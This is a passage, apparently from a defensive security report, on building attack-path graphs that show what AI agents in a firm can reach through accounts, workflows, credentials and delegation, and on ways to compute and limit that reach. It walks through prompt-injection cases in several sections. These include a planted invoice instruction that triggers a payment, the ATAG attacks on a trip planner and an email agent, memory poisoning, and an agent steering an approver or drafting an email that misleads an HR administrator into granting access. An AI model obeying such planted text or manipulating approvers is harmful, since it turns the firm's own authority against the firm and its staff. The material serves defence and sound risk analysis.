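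The software can now search for paths from ordinary accounts to Tier 0. According to *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022), BloodHound returns the path with the fewest steps, because an intruder could fail or get caught at each one.

Defenders also need to know which edges to remove. Suppose five technicians in the example also have administrator rights on the reporting server. The directory is then exposed to 35 accounts. Taking one salesperson out of the group leaves 34, and removing the group's rights on the server leaves only the five technicians. If directory administrators stop logging in to that server, all 35 paths disappear, and nobody in sales or technical support loses access. Practitioners use the term "choke point" for a point that many paths run through.

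Heat-ray searched for choke points, in the form of a small set of edges whose removal would split the map into large separate parts. It presented 900 suggestions at a time and learned from the ones the administrator rejected before presenting more. Over ten rounds, its developers accepted 1,745 of 9,000 suggestions, following guidelines they had worked out with the organisation's administrators. The early ones mostly removed administrator rights from very large groups and changed automated scripts that logged in to many machines with powerful accounts. From the third round on, most restricted where powerful accounts could log in.

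Dunagan and colleagues also tested whether simpler rules would do as well. They took 1,000 random machines and counted how many could still be used to start a snowball attack on over 1,000 others.

| Repairs | Starting machines that could still reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Remove administrator rights from the riskiest groups | Over 503 |
| Limit the riskiest accounts to one machine each | Over 776 |
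| Both rules together | Over 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The simpler rules ranked a group by multiplying its number of members by the number of machines it administered, and ranked accounts in a similar way. They counted only what was one step away in each direction, which is comparable to rating an agent by its direct reach. Following whole chains made a large difference, at least in this network.

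### What an account can reach, and who can reach an asset

Analysts can read the same map in two directions. Outbound analysis follows the edges forward from an account to find everything that the account can reach. The salesperson's account leads to the reporting server, the administrator's account, the directory and then the whole firm. Inbound analysis follows the edges backward from an asset to find everyone who can reach it. Besides the administrators themselves, the 30 salespeople and five technicians can reach the directory.

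Both approaches date from the start of the field. Swiler and Phillips described building the graph backward from a goal, but noted that one could also build it forward from a starting point to explore every possible consequence. The backward search in the paper that Longstaff and Wing reproduce saves effort because it never examines weaknesses irrelevant to the goal.

Inbound analysis suits a team that knows what it wants to protect, and companies usually begin with it. According to SpecterOps' 2025 report on attack-path management, the primary focus in practice is almost always on restricting access to the most privileged identities. Dunagan and colleagues objected to looking only at a few valuable machines, since a large organisation can't accept losing thousands of ordinary desktops either. Outbound analysis would show that danger. A risk rating also needs outbound analysis, because the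 rating of an account or agent concerns what could follow if it did something harmful.

### How exposed real networks are

Heat-ray still provides the most detailed measurement. Its data covered one organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007, with 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million edges. The 981 dangerous starting machines in the table above came from a random sample of 1,000 machines that someone had logged in to during that time.

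That count was based on the assumption that people who had logged in to a machine once would do so again. Dunagan and colleagues also tested the assumptions most favourable to the defender, that no login ever recurred and that credentials vanished from memory immediately. From 100 random machines, the median attack still reached over 700 others within a day and over 1,000 within four days. All three researchers worked at Microsoft, whose products were the subject, but the result did not favour the company. The main limitation is that the study covered one organisation, almost 20 years ago.

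More recent figures are less precise. Ngo cites a 2025 finding by SpecterOps that about 70% of users in the networks it surveyed had at least one path to Tier 0. SpecterOps sells a commercial version of BloodHound, Ngo gives no sample size, and companies that let a security firm map their networks may not be typical. Ngo also cites a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates in which penetration testers fully compromised up to 82% of the networks they assessed. That figure is a maximum and covers every method the testers used, not only attack paths.

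If figures close to these are typical, many accounts would be hard to tell apart by what they can reach. An account that can reach Tier 0 can reach practically everything, so about 70% of the users in those networks would have the same maximum reach. Their ratings would be accurate but would reflect the state of the network more than any particular account. Ratings based on reach would be more informative after a firm had removed the worst choke points, or if they also accounted for the difficulty of each path.

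### Possible paths and likely paths

An edge on the map shows that someone could take a step, but not how likely they are to take it. A path that needs one stolen password can therefore look much the same as one that needs six unlikely events in a row.

One response is to give each edge a probability. Swiler and Phillips suggested estimating these by asking experts, counting past attacks and running experiments. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole attack works is the product of the probabilities along its path. But good numbers are hard to find. Sheyner and colleagues calculated that an intruder in their small network had a 0.2 chance of succeeding unnoticed. That figure came directly from the 0.8 chance of detection they had arbitrarily given to the only step in the best attack that could trigger an alarm.

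Observed behaviour can provide better numbers for some edges. *Breaking The Attack Graph* (Simakov, 2018) estimated from past activity how likely each user was to connect from one computer to another. To detect intruders, the software removed the usual connections from each day's map and looked for suspicious patterns in the rest, such as a chain of logins from machine to machine. These estimates are less useful for predicting what an intruder will do, since an intruder may deliberately use a connection that nobody else uses.

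The slides *BloodHound and the Adversary Resilience Methodology* describe a team that found a set of risky permissions in a directory. The team worried that removing them would break something, so it watched the logs for 14 months. It saw no relevant activity and removed the permissions, and nothing broke. Five months later, an attack called PrivExchange made headlines. The lack of activity was useful evidence that the permissions were safe to remove, but it didn't show that they were harmless.

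### Missing and incorrect data

In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested how well the attack graph tool MulVAL predicts real attacks. They set up the networks of eight fictitious organisations, with 199 target machines, and gave MulVAL the results of a commercial vulnerability scanner. Two teams of Swedish government and military specialists then attacked the networks for two days. They broke into 29% of the machines that MulVAL had rated impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for machines it had rated possible to compromise.

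The conditions were unusual, with deliberately outdated software and simulated employees who opened every attachment. Sommestad and Sandström attributed the problems mainly to scanner errors and the way MulVAL interpreted information about vulnerabilities. They did not blame the tool's logic, which should give correct answers from correct data. They cited earlier research in which scanners detected only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network.

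Maps of identities should do better, because systems record group memberships and administrator rights directly and nobody has to infer them from a scan. Sommestad and Sandström did not test such a map, though, and the records have gaps too. Heat-ray scanned administrator rights periodically, so it could miss recent changes, and a compromised machine could return false information about who had rights on it.

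Developers disagree about whether to include uncertain edges. Heat-ray included every login it had seen and treated each one as permanent. This overstates the danger, but any improvement on the map is also a real one. Shamir, by contrast, leaves out several kinds of relationship for AI agents until the software can collect and validate them reliably. That makes sense for a team with limited time, which would soon stop trusting a tool that reported nonexistent paths. It is less safe for a risk rating, because a missing edge makes an account look harmless. A firm that used such a map for ratings would have to treat "no path found" as provisional.

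### More paths than anyone can fix

Large networks contain far too many risky permissions to remove them all, and people need some of them for their work. Ngo therefore argues that defenders should choose a few repairs that cut the most paths, and ask administrators which ones are feasible before settling on a plan. In the Heat-ray study, administrators judged fewer than one in five suggestions feasible, but those were enough to reduce the number of dangerous starting machines by 96%. Reviewing the suggestions took under three hours, although carrying out 1,745 changes would presumably take much longer.

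The last 41 machines were harder to deal with. Dunagan and colleagues doubted that the number could reach zero, since people who administer important systems have to log in somewhere. For paths that have to stay open, Ngo studies where to place decoys, which are fake accounts or machines that no employee has reason to touch. An intruder who follows a path through a decoy sets off an alarm, ideally early enough for defenders to respond before the intruder reaches Tier 0. Even a thorough clean-up does not last, because new paths appear as administrators make mistakes or log in where they shouldn't.

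## What a map of an agent's access has to contain

An access map like BloodHound's can show that the HR administrator's account controls the HR system. To show that the meeting assistant also leads to that system, the map must include the assistant, the workflow it starts, and the fact that the workflow runs under the administrator's account. An access map that covers agents therefore needs new kinds of nodes and edges.

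### The nodes

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agent systems with six sets. Four contain agents, tools, users, and the databases from which agents retrieve text. The other two contain actions. An agent acts by calling a tool or sending a message to another agent, and it receives requests from users, results from tools and text from databases. Its memory works much like another database. Ji and colleagues built this model for software that monitors agents and blocks forbidden sequences of actions, and it suits that job. But the model doesn't include accounts, so the meeting assistant would look the same whether the workflow ran under an HR administrator's account or under one that can only create calendar entries.

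A map of reach has to add identities, credentials and workflows. For the 400-person firm, the nodes would be:

- agents, such as the meeting assistant and the CV ranker, and any outside agents they talk to
- users, plus a node for "anyone", because some agents need no sign-in
- machine identities, which are accounts that belong to software
- credentials, kept apart from identities because one key can open many accounts
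- tools, such as the one that sends mail
- workflows, such as the one the colleague built
- data stores and business systems, including the mailbox, the shared files, the HR system and each agent's memory

According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, new agents built in Copilot Studio get an identity designed for agents once an organisation turns that feature on, while agents built earlier have an ordinary application registration. A search for only the new kind of identity would miss the older agents.

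Some agents are not on any official list. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, call these "shadow agents". An employee sets one up with a shared key or a personal login, and the systems it contacts may receive no identification except the key. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording which tools each agent can call, which sources can influence it, which other agents it can create and who is accountable for it. They warn that burdensome registration rules drive people to build agents in secret.

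### The edges

Each edge points from whoever has some control to whatever they control.

| Edge | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|
| May invoke | A user or agent | An agent, tool or workflow |
| May edit | A user or agent | An agent, tool or workflow |
| Acts as | An agent, tool or workflow | The identity whose permissions it uses |
| Delegates to | An agent or workflow | Another agent or workflow |
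| Holds the credential for | A user, machine or template | An identity |
| Can write what another system will run | A user or agent | The system that runs it |

The meeting assistant's route to the personnel files needs only two of these kinds of edge. The assistant is allowed to invoke the workflow, and the workflow acts as the colleague. The colleague's administrator rights, an edge of the older kind, then lead to the HR system.

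The extension Shamir describes adds edges like these to BloodHound Enterprise for Microsoft's agent platforms. It was still in preview in July 2026, according to SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026). The extension covers agent identities in Entra (Microsoft's cloud directory), agents built in Copilot Studio, workflows built in Power Automate, and part of the developer platform Azure AI Foundry. It also links each agent identity to the matching machine identity already on the map, so a path can continue past the agent into the firm's cloud servers and data.

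### Who may start an agent, and who may change it

The value of permission to use an agent depends on what the agent can do for the person who asks, but the permission looks harmless and companies grant it freely. If an agent requires no sign-in, the map's edge for this permission starts at "anyone". If the agent also works under an employee's account, Shamir calls this an anonymous-to-authenticated bridge.

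The firm might have good reasons for both settings. A customer-service agent has to be public, and it may need an account to look up orders. Shamir locates the fault in the combination, which breaks security's clean source principle that whatever a privileged identity depends on should be at least as trustworthy as that identity. Different teams may review public access and the account on separate screens, and neither team sees that the agent connects the two.

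Permission to edit a workflow is stronger than permission to run it. Someone who can edit the colleague's workflow could add a step that exports the personnel files, without needing the assistant. A map that merged the two permissions into a single "has access" edge would show the 30 people who can run a workflow as having the same power as the two who can rewrite it.

Administrative roles also let their holders make edits, and the roles' names can be misleading. In April 2026, Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reported on a Microsoft role intended for managing agents. Anyone who held it could become the owner of a machine identity unrelated to agents, add a credential and sign in as that identity. Before Microsoft fixed this, a map based on the role's description would have omitted the role's most dangerous edges.

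### Whose permissions the agent uses

Shamir draws an acts-as edge only after the software has confirmed that an agent uses an identity other than the signed-in user's. This makes sense because the extension is meant to find what an intruder would gain by taking over an employee's account, and an agent with only the employee's own permissions adds nothing to that.

Suppose a meeting assistant borrows the permissions of whoever is using it. When it works for the finance director, it can do what the director can do, and an attacker could exploit that by planting an instruction in the director's mailbox. A map for rating agents would therefore need an acts-as edge from the assistant to each person who uses it, with a note that the edge exists only while that person is signed in.

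Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that most organisations give their agents more access than they realise. The access builds up through the agent's tools, knowledge sources and identity, and nobody grants it in one obvious step.

Delegation makes it harder to tell whom an agent is acting for. A chain of Power Automate workflows can lose the original user's identity, and Surapani and colleagues describe the same loss when one agent hands work to another. The first agent summarises the task and the second gets only part of the context, so the system at the end can verify the caller but not whose task it is or what limits applied. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata in which only 28% of organisations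 could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their environments.

Well-designed delegation narrows authority at each step. An agent asked to summarise a document shouldn't also receive the right to change it. So a "delegates to" edge should show which authority is passed on. Without that, whoever rates the risk has to assume either that all of it is, which overstates the reach of careful systems, or that none of it is, which misses the access that careless systems pass on.

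### One credential behind hundreds of agents

In Entra, an organisation creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint. *Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026) lists four objects behind each agent: the blueprint, its local representative in an organisation's directory, the agent identity, and an optional user account that gives the agent a mailbox. Microsoft states that the credentials, such as passwords or keys, are stored on the blueprint. The other three objects have no credentials of their own.

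Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes how an agent signs in. The software presents the blueprint's credential and specifies an agent identity, and Entra returns a token. The software then exchanges that token for a second one, which lets it act as the agent. Anyone with the blueprint's credential can do the same for every other agent made from that blueprint, up to 250 in each organisation's directory, and each may have different permissions.

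On the map, the blueprint is one node with up to 250 "holds the credential for" edges. It also leads to identities that do not exist yet. Bertram notes that the blueprint's local representative has permission to create new agent identities, and that an administrator can't revoke this permission without disabling or removing the representative.

These edges run only downward. Nobody can add a credential to an individual agent identity, so taking over the meeting assistant does not by itself give access to its siblings. The blueprint therefore matters mostly for working out who can reach the assistant. It would also affect what the assistant can reach if its key were stored on the computer where the assistant runs, in a file the assistant could read.

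Blueprints also make permissions harder to find. An organisation can grant permissions once, at the blueprint, and every agent made from it inherits them. Datadog Security Labs found in June 2026 that Entra applied inherited permissions when it issued a token but did not display them on the agent identity. Semperis' *Exploring the Microsoft Graph data model* describes two recent additions to a test version of Microsoft's data interface that list inherited permissions. A collection script that doesn't query these additions will record less access than the agents have.

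The blueprint may belong to a supplier rather than the firm. A supplier can publish a blueprint in its own directory and use it to create agents in its customers' directories. If someone adds a key to it on the supplier's side, that key also works for the customers' agents. Datadog Security Labs compares this with the Midnight Blizzard incident, in which intruders compromised an application in one organisation's directory and gained elevated privileges in another. Microsoft limits the damage by barring agents from Global Administrator, the most powerful directory role, but it still allows roles such as Exchange Administrator, which covers the mail system.

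### Writing what another system will run

Suppose a server runs a script from the firm's code repository every night. An agent that may change the script can do anything the server's account can do, even though the agent has no login or permissions on the server. The same applies to spreadsheets that a payroll system imports and to templates used to fill in contracts.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives a general test for connections of this sort between agents. Let W(U) be the actions by which agent U writes to something, and R(V) the actions by which agent V reads something. The two agents have what Parisel calls a resource meeting, running from U to V, if the set

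M(U, V) = {(a, b) : a ∈ W(U), b ∈ R(V), node(a) = node(b)}

is not empty, where node(a) is the resource that action a affects. In plain terms, U can write to something that V reads.

At the 400-person firm, the test could reveal a connection that nobody planned. The meeting assistant can open the shared files. If it can also write to them, and they include the folder of job applications, it can change what the CV ranker reads, even though neither agent's tool list includes the other. The assistant could then alter the results of the ranker, which is high-risk under the EU AI Act, although the assistant itself is not.

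A rating should label a server that runs a script differently from an agent that reads a document, though Parisel's test treats all readers alike. The server will do exactly what the script says, while the agent may follow an instruction in the document, ignore it or report it.

### Edges that SpecterOps leaves out

Shamir lists several relationships that the extension does not yet draw:

- connection sharing, where one person lets colleagues use a stored sign-in to another service
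- the link from a stored sign-in to the identity behind it
- run-only access, which lets someone start a workflow without being able to change it
- much of Azure AI Foundry, including the agents themselves and the messages between them

Microsoft's platforms don't offer a clean way to list all of these. Shamir holds that a graph is useful only if its makers can defend what every edge means.

The missing link between a sign-in and its identity could hide the route that makes the meeting assistant dangerous. The extension records which workflows an agent uses and which stored sign-ins those workflows use. If Shamir's description means what it appears to mean, the map would connect the assistant to the workflow and the workflow to the stored sign-in, but not the sign-in to the colleague's account. An analyst could fill the gap by checking the sign-in by hand, but an automatic rating would be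 too low.

The software that collects the data deliberately does not read passwords, keys or the contents of key vaults, where firms store such secrets. This is a sensible precaution, since a tool that copied every secret would be a valuable target for intruders. But it leaves another gap in the map, which can show that an agent's project connects to a vault but not what the keys inside would open.

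### Where authority comes from and where text comes from

Even a complete list of permissions would not show how information moves. It would show that the meeting assistant may read the shared files and send mail, but not whether text from a confidential draft can end up in a stranger's inbox.

Surapani and colleagues keep two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the human user, through the organisation that runs the agent, to the agent, any sub-agents and the tools. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. This second graph includes instructions, retrieved documents, memory entries, tool results and the places where information leaves the system.

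A tool appears in both the delegation graph and the provenance graph. The mailbox, for example, is something the assistant has authority to read and also a source of text written by strangers. Surapani and colleagues say the system should consult both graphs before the assistant calls a tool. The delegation graph shows what authority is available, and the provenance graph shows whether the text that prompted the call came from a source entitled to use that authority.

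The provenance graph also exposes a risk that comes from combining permissions. An assistant that reads someone's calendar, location, email and contacts can work out relationships that none of the four discloses alone. Surapani and colleagues compare this with an old problem in database security, where permitted queries can together reveal a protected figure. They found proposals for limiting the risk, such as tracking where each piece of information came from, but no settled solution.

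*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design, a single graph in which an edge means that a source has permission to "access or influence" another. That works for checking whether a particular action was legitimate, which is the paper's aim. But a map of reach has to separate access from influence, because being allowed to read an agent's notes is very different from being allowed to steer the agent.

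### Prompt injection as an edge

Prompt injection connects the two graphs. If an agent follows an instruction planted in an email, the sender has used the agent's authority without having any of their own. On the map, this is an edge to the agent from anyone who can write something it reads, and through it the sender may be able to use everything the agent can reach.

Surapani and colleagues trace an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without specifying that the task was read-only. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment service accepts it. Every system has checked the caller's identity correctly. The severity of the outcome depends on the authority the agent held at that moment, and the attacker's text needn't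 be sophisticated.

The meeting assistant requires a sign-in, so it isn't a public agent in Shamir's sense. But anyone can send it mail, and anyone who can edit the shared files can add text for it to read. A guest may also be able to feed it text by reading out a carefully worded sentence in a meeting it transcribes. All of these people have a possible path to the HR system, although most have no account at the firm.

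An agent may also save a planted instruction in its memory and read it weeks later as part of its own notes. Surapani and colleagues cite experiments in which agents could be more vulnerable to false memories than to direct injection, and others in which a few planted documents reliably steered the answers of a system that searched a large collection. The map needs edges for tool suppliers too, because a model reads each tool's description before using the tool, and a malicious supplier can hide instructions there.

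These edges are less certain than a group membership. Developers train models to prioritize users' instructions over text the models come across, and filters catch some attacks. Surapani and colleagues argue that such measures make attacks less likely to succeed but don't remove the path. A failure rate of a few per cent may be acceptable for the quality of a text, but not for irreversible actions, because an attacker can keep trying.

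Other defences operate outside the model. One system, CaMeL, works out the steps of a task from the user's own request, so text the agent reads later can't change which steps it takes. Another removes an agent's write access once the agent has read untrusted material, until someone authorises it again. Whoever draws the map could reasonably delete or shorten an injection edge if software enforces a rule like these, and keep the edge if the only protection is the model's training.

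Clean logs would not be enough to justify deleting the link between emails and the agent's actions from the map, because showing that an email caused an action requires knowing which of its inputs the agent was following. Siu and colleagues point out that this information is not explicitly available, so one has to infer it from the workings of a neural network.

Nearly every useful agent probably reads something that outsiders can write, so "anyone" would have an edge to nearly every agent, which makes incoming edges poor at telling agents apart. Incoming edges affect who might use an agent's reach without changing the reach itself. Outgoing edges do extend it, so if the meeting assistant can write something that a payments agent reads, the payments agent's powers may belong on the assistant's map.

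### Approval power and channels that work both ways

An agent can give others access that it doesn't have itself. Suppose the firm has another agent that handles requests for access to folders. A review of its permissions would find little to worry about because it can't read any personnel files, but it can approve someone else's request to read all of them. Parisel calls this gatekeeping and argues that conventional permission reviews may miss it.

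Parisel records the power to approve access as a separate relation, which holds when approval authority at one place can authorise, enable or release access at another. The firm's security staff have to supply this information, because two agents can work on the same part of the system without either being able to let the other in. The map should also label this relation separately, because approving access for an accomplice and reading the files oneself, though both harmful, leave different traces and need different remedies.

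Approval power becomes more worrying when someone can influence the approver. In an example from Parisel, one agent writes evidence to a review queue, and a second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release something the first wants. Both agents stay within their narrow permissions, but the first can shape the evidence the second uses to decide. Parisel calls this decision manipulation. At the 400-person firm, the meeting assistant might be able to do it with a single email to the folder-access agent.

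Parisel also treats any channel between two agents as open in both directions, even if the work appears to flow one way. If the meeting assistant could ask an outside research agent to look up the people attending a meeting, a permission map would normally show one edge, from the assistant to the researcher, because the assistant gives the orders. But the assistant also reads the researcher's reply, which could contain a planted instruction that the researcher picked up from a web page.

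This cautious rule has a drawback. If every channel runs both ways, each agent in a connected group can reach all the others, so they all have the same reach. A simple scheduling agent would get the same rating as a payments agent three channels away. Parisel acknowledges that the model does not account for how well a channel filters messages or checks who sent them. Recording the return direction as possible influence, separate from authority, would keep the warning without giving every agent the same rating.

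The model is also purely theoretical. Parisel demonstrates it on an invented company, and the model does not represent time, conditional approvals or delays in withdrawing access. A firm could still add its two points about approval and replies to a map, because they don't depend on the rest of the mathematics.

### What no configuration file shows

A map built from an agent's settings will miss some of what the agent can reach, however carefully the firm collects them. An agent that operates a web browser may have only that one tool on its list, but it can use every site where the browser is signed in. A shell, the program for typing commands to a computer, is also listed as one tool. If a key to the firm's cloud account is stored in a file on that computer, the agent may be able to use it. Surapani and colleagues note that the description of a tool such as "execute command" may omit its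 side effects.

A sandbox confines an agent to certain files and network addresses. It can stop a command from wiping the disk, but it can't filter out emails that don't belong to the task. A cautious map would give the browser an acts-as edge to every account signed in there and treat the shell as holding every credential within its sandbox. Both assumptions will often overstate what happens in practice.

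People are harder to map. Suppose the meeting assistant drafts a follow-up email that says "please give the contractor access to the personnel folder, as we agreed on Tuesday". Nobody agreed to that, but the HR administrator trusts the email and grants the access. The assistant has changed who can read the personnel files without using any permission beyond sending mail. It seems more useful to limit edges to people whose job is to act on what an agent produces, such as the clerk who pays the invoices it has checked, or the recruiter who works from the CV ranker's list. Drawing an edge to everyone who reads the assistant's messages would connect it to the whole firm.

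Outside services also have connections of their own. If the meeting assistant sends recordings to a transcription supplier, the firm can see that connection but not the supplier's subcontractors, the agents the supplier runs or the accounts those agents use. The supplier, in turn, may recognise the assistant's platform but not know which employee prompted a request. The firm can ask the supplier for a list of its connections, but would have little means of checking it. Until the firm has an answer, it can draw the service as a node marked "unknown", so that a path ending there counts as unfinished rather than safe.

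## How to compute what an agent can reach

Once a firm has a map of its agents, accounts and systems, a short program can work out what any agent on the map could affect. The reach of an agent a, written R(a), is the smallest set of nodes that meets two conditions:

- a is in R(a).
- If u is in R(a) and an edge runs from u to v, then v is in R(a).

The word "smallest" is necessary because the whole map also meets both conditions. The smallest such set contains only a and the nodes reachable from a in one or more steps.

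A graph search finds this set:

1. Mark the agent as reached and put it on a list.
2. Take the oldest node off the list and look at every edge that leaves it.
3. If an edge leads to an unmarked node, mark that node and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty. The marked nodes are R(a).

The marks keep the program from looping forever when two accounts control each other. Each node joins the list at most once and the program looks at each edge at most once, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus edges. An ordinary computer could search even the Heat-ray map, with its 4.5 million edges, in seconds. A firm with 500 agents would run 500 searches, one from each agent. To find every agent that can reach the payroll system, it needs only one search that follows the edges backward from payroll.

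The same search can show a shortest path to each node if the program records which edge it used to get there. Listing every path is much harder. If a graph has 20 stages with two nodes at each, there can be over a million paths through it, but the search only marks about 40 nodes.

### The meeting assistant's reach

Suppose the 400-person firm adds detail to its map. The colleague whose account runs the workflow controls both the HR records and payroll. The assistant can write to the shared files, which include a script. A nightly build job, which automatically assembles the firm's software, runs that script and has a key to the customer database. To keep the example small, the map leaves out the people who receive the assistant's emails and treats the current user's account as part of the assistant.

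| Node the program examines | New nodes it finds |
|---|---|
| Meeting assistant | Calendar, mailbox, shared files, workflow |
| Calendar | None |
| Mailbox | None |
| Shared files | Nightly build job |
| Workflow | Colleague's account |
| Nightly build job | Customer database |
| Colleague's account | HR records, payroll |
| Customer database, HR records, payroll | None |

The assistant's direct reach is the four nodes in the first row. Its transitive reach is nine nodes, not counting the assistant itself. These include the customer database, even though the assistant has no login there and nobody connected the two on purpose.

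The firm can test a repair by changing the map and running the search again.

| Change to the map | Nodes the assistant can reach |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| The shared files become read-only for the assistant | 7 |
| The workflow runs under the invoking user's own limited account | 6 |
| Both changes | 4 |

With both changes, the assistant's transitive reach equals its direct reach. If the assistant has to save its summaries in the shared files, the firm could instead move the script to a folder that the assistant can't write to, which would also cut off the build job. A plain count of nodes treats a calendar and a payroll system alike, so a risk rating would also have to weight them by importance.

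### Steps that need several conditions

Some steps need more than one thing at once. Suppose the payroll system accepts a change only after someone enters a code that it sends to the finance team's mailbox. An edge from the colleague's account to payroll would then overstate what the account can do, while leaving the edge out would hide a real route. A logical rule describes the situation correctly:

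X can change payroll if X can act as the colleague and X can read the finance mailbox.

To compute reach with such rules, the program can work as MulVAL does, applying every rule whose conditions hold and adding the resulting facts until no new ones appear. This is still fast because, once the rules name specific accounts and systems, the work grows in proportion to their total length. In the example, the assistant can't read the finance mailbox, so it can't get to payroll and its reach falls to eight. If someone later lets the assistant read that mailbox to summarise the finance team's messages, its reach will include payroll again.

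A rule with an exception, such as "unless an alarm has locked the account", breaks MulVAL's assumption that intruders keep the access they gain, so the order of the steps matters again.

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications with several agents. Its facts record which agent receives the user's request, which agents pass data to each other, which language model each agent uses and which safeguards are missing. Under one rule, an agent is open to prompt injection if it receives the user's request, its model has a known weakness to the attack, and no software cleans the input. Other rules describe how a compromised agent affects the next one.

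They tried this on two applications they had also attacked. One was a trip planner in which one agent picks a city, another researches it on the web and a third writes the itinerary. The attacker added to the request an instruction to favour a particular blog. Hidden text on the blog praised a fictitious bar, and the itinerary sent the traveller to a location of the attacker's choice. The other application answered email. The attacker's message asked for a list of recent emails with subjects like "Confidential", and the agent that drafts replies sent back their senders, subjects and opening words.

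For each application, ATAG produced a graph that contained the attack. But Gandhi and colleagues had written the rules to describe these attacks, so the result shows that the rules can express them and is little evidence of whether ATAG would find an attack nobody had thought of. They did not report false alarms or running times, and they left larger systems to future work. The supporting database of model weaknesses had 44 records, drawn from three papers and the team's own experiments. ATAG's facts about agents name the tools but not the accounts the tools run under, so someone would have to add the fact that the workflow acts as the colleague before ATAG could find the meeting assistant's route to payroll.

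### Accidents and attackers

R(a) contains everything an agent could affect, however unlikely the route. Estimating how likely a route is requires an assumption about what goes wrong.

The path to payroll has three steps: the assistant starts the workflow, the workflow uses the colleague's account, and the account changes a payroll record. Suppose, for illustration, that each step goes wrong by accident with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that all three go wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 1 in 125. Any such figure must be stated per some unit, such as a meeting. If the chance is 0.008 per meeting, the firm has about an 87% chance of at least one such accident in 250 meetings.

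An attacker who is steering the assistant chooses each step deliberately, so multiplying the accident probabilities makes no sense. If the three steps are technically possible, the attacker may be almost certain to complete them. The remaining uncertainty is whether the attacker can take control of the assistant. If a planted email takes control one time in five, the chance of reaching payroll with one email is about 0.2, which is 25 times the accident figure. With 20 independent attempts, it is about 0.99.

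Even for accidents, the steps may not be independent. If the assistant misreads "update Dana's salary review" as an instruction to change Dana's salary, the same mistake could carry through all three steps, and the probability of completing them all could be close to 0.2. ATAG's path scores have this problem. The software multiplies the scores along each path and ranks the paths by the result, but every agent in both test applications used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so a message that fools one agent may well fool the next.

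Which edges to count also depends on the assumed threat. The assistant could accidentally overwrite the build script and break the nightly job, but it is very unlikely to write working code that copies the customer database by accident, while an attacker would do so on purpose. A firm concerned only with accidents might reasonably stop the search at the build job, which gives a reach of eight. A thief who copies the assistant's credential is more dangerous than either the assistant's accidents or such an attacker, because the thief can send any request the credential permits, including ones the assistant's tools don't offer.

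### Checking each action as it happens

Knowing what an agent can do is not enough to tell whether a particular action would be wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that the same command to delete a file can be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on who asked for it and what the task is. Some researchers therefore check actions while the agent runs, using a small graph of the current task.

*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2027; already in circulation in July 2026) describes one such system. A language model reads the task and the record of the agent's work so far, then fills in a structured form with the task's intent, the protected data, the actions, any preconditions and the places where data may go. Ordinary code turns the form into a permission graph. Labels such as "secret" spread along the graph's edges from one step to the next, unless a trusted operation such as redaction removes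 them.

Before each action that has an outside effect, a solver checks the graph against the firm's rules. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. One rule might be:

For every node v, it is not the case that v carries secret data and v may send to the network.

If the action would break a rule, FAVA blocks it and reports the path that caused the conflict. It also blocks actions that break no rule if the task looks sensitive or ambiguous. FAVA could let the meeting assistant use both the mailbox and the shared files but block an email to an outsider after the assistant had opened a confidential draft. FAVA examines only the next action, while R(a) covers everything the agent might ever do.

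Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases from four sets.

| Test set | Violations blocked | Harmless actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 |
| ActPlane, recorded traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 |
| Total | 631 of 638 | 94 of 163 |

FAVA made the right decision in 725 cases, or 90.5%, but most of the cases were violations, so blocking every action would have scored about 80%. On OctoBench, blocking everything would have scored 92.6%, slightly better than FAVA's 90.8%. On OpenAgentSafety, a simple text filter blocked everything and tied with FAVA. FAVA's perfect score on the recorded traces doesn't show much either, because the benchmark supplied the evidence of each violation and FAVA did not have to find it.

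Most of the errors came from the language model misreading the task. In one case it missed a repository's rules about testing, so the solver didn't have them to enforce and allowed the action. In another, FAVA blocked an apology because it quoted the offensive remark that the user was apologising for. The solver's guarantee covers only the graph it receives. The median check took less than a millisecond, after a setup of about 19 seconds, but no graph had more than ten nodes. The meeting assistant's map alone has ten, so these timings are weak evidence of how long checks would take on a whole company's map.

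### Authority that narrows along a call path

The meeting assistant gets to payroll because the workflow brings all of the colleague's authority with it. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, propose a different rule for combining authority. When one agent or service calls another, the call keeps only the permissions that every participant has. For a path through participants 1 to k, with tool sets T₁ to Tₖ, the permitted tools are

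T(path) = T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ … ∩ Tₖ

where ∩ means "the tools that appear in both sets". Suppose a planning agent may search and write, and it hands work to an agent that may search, write and send email. Along that path, only searching and writing are allowed. The rest of the policy also tightens at each step. The call takes the stricter of the two security profiles and the smaller budget, and if either participant needs human approval for an action, the call needs it too.

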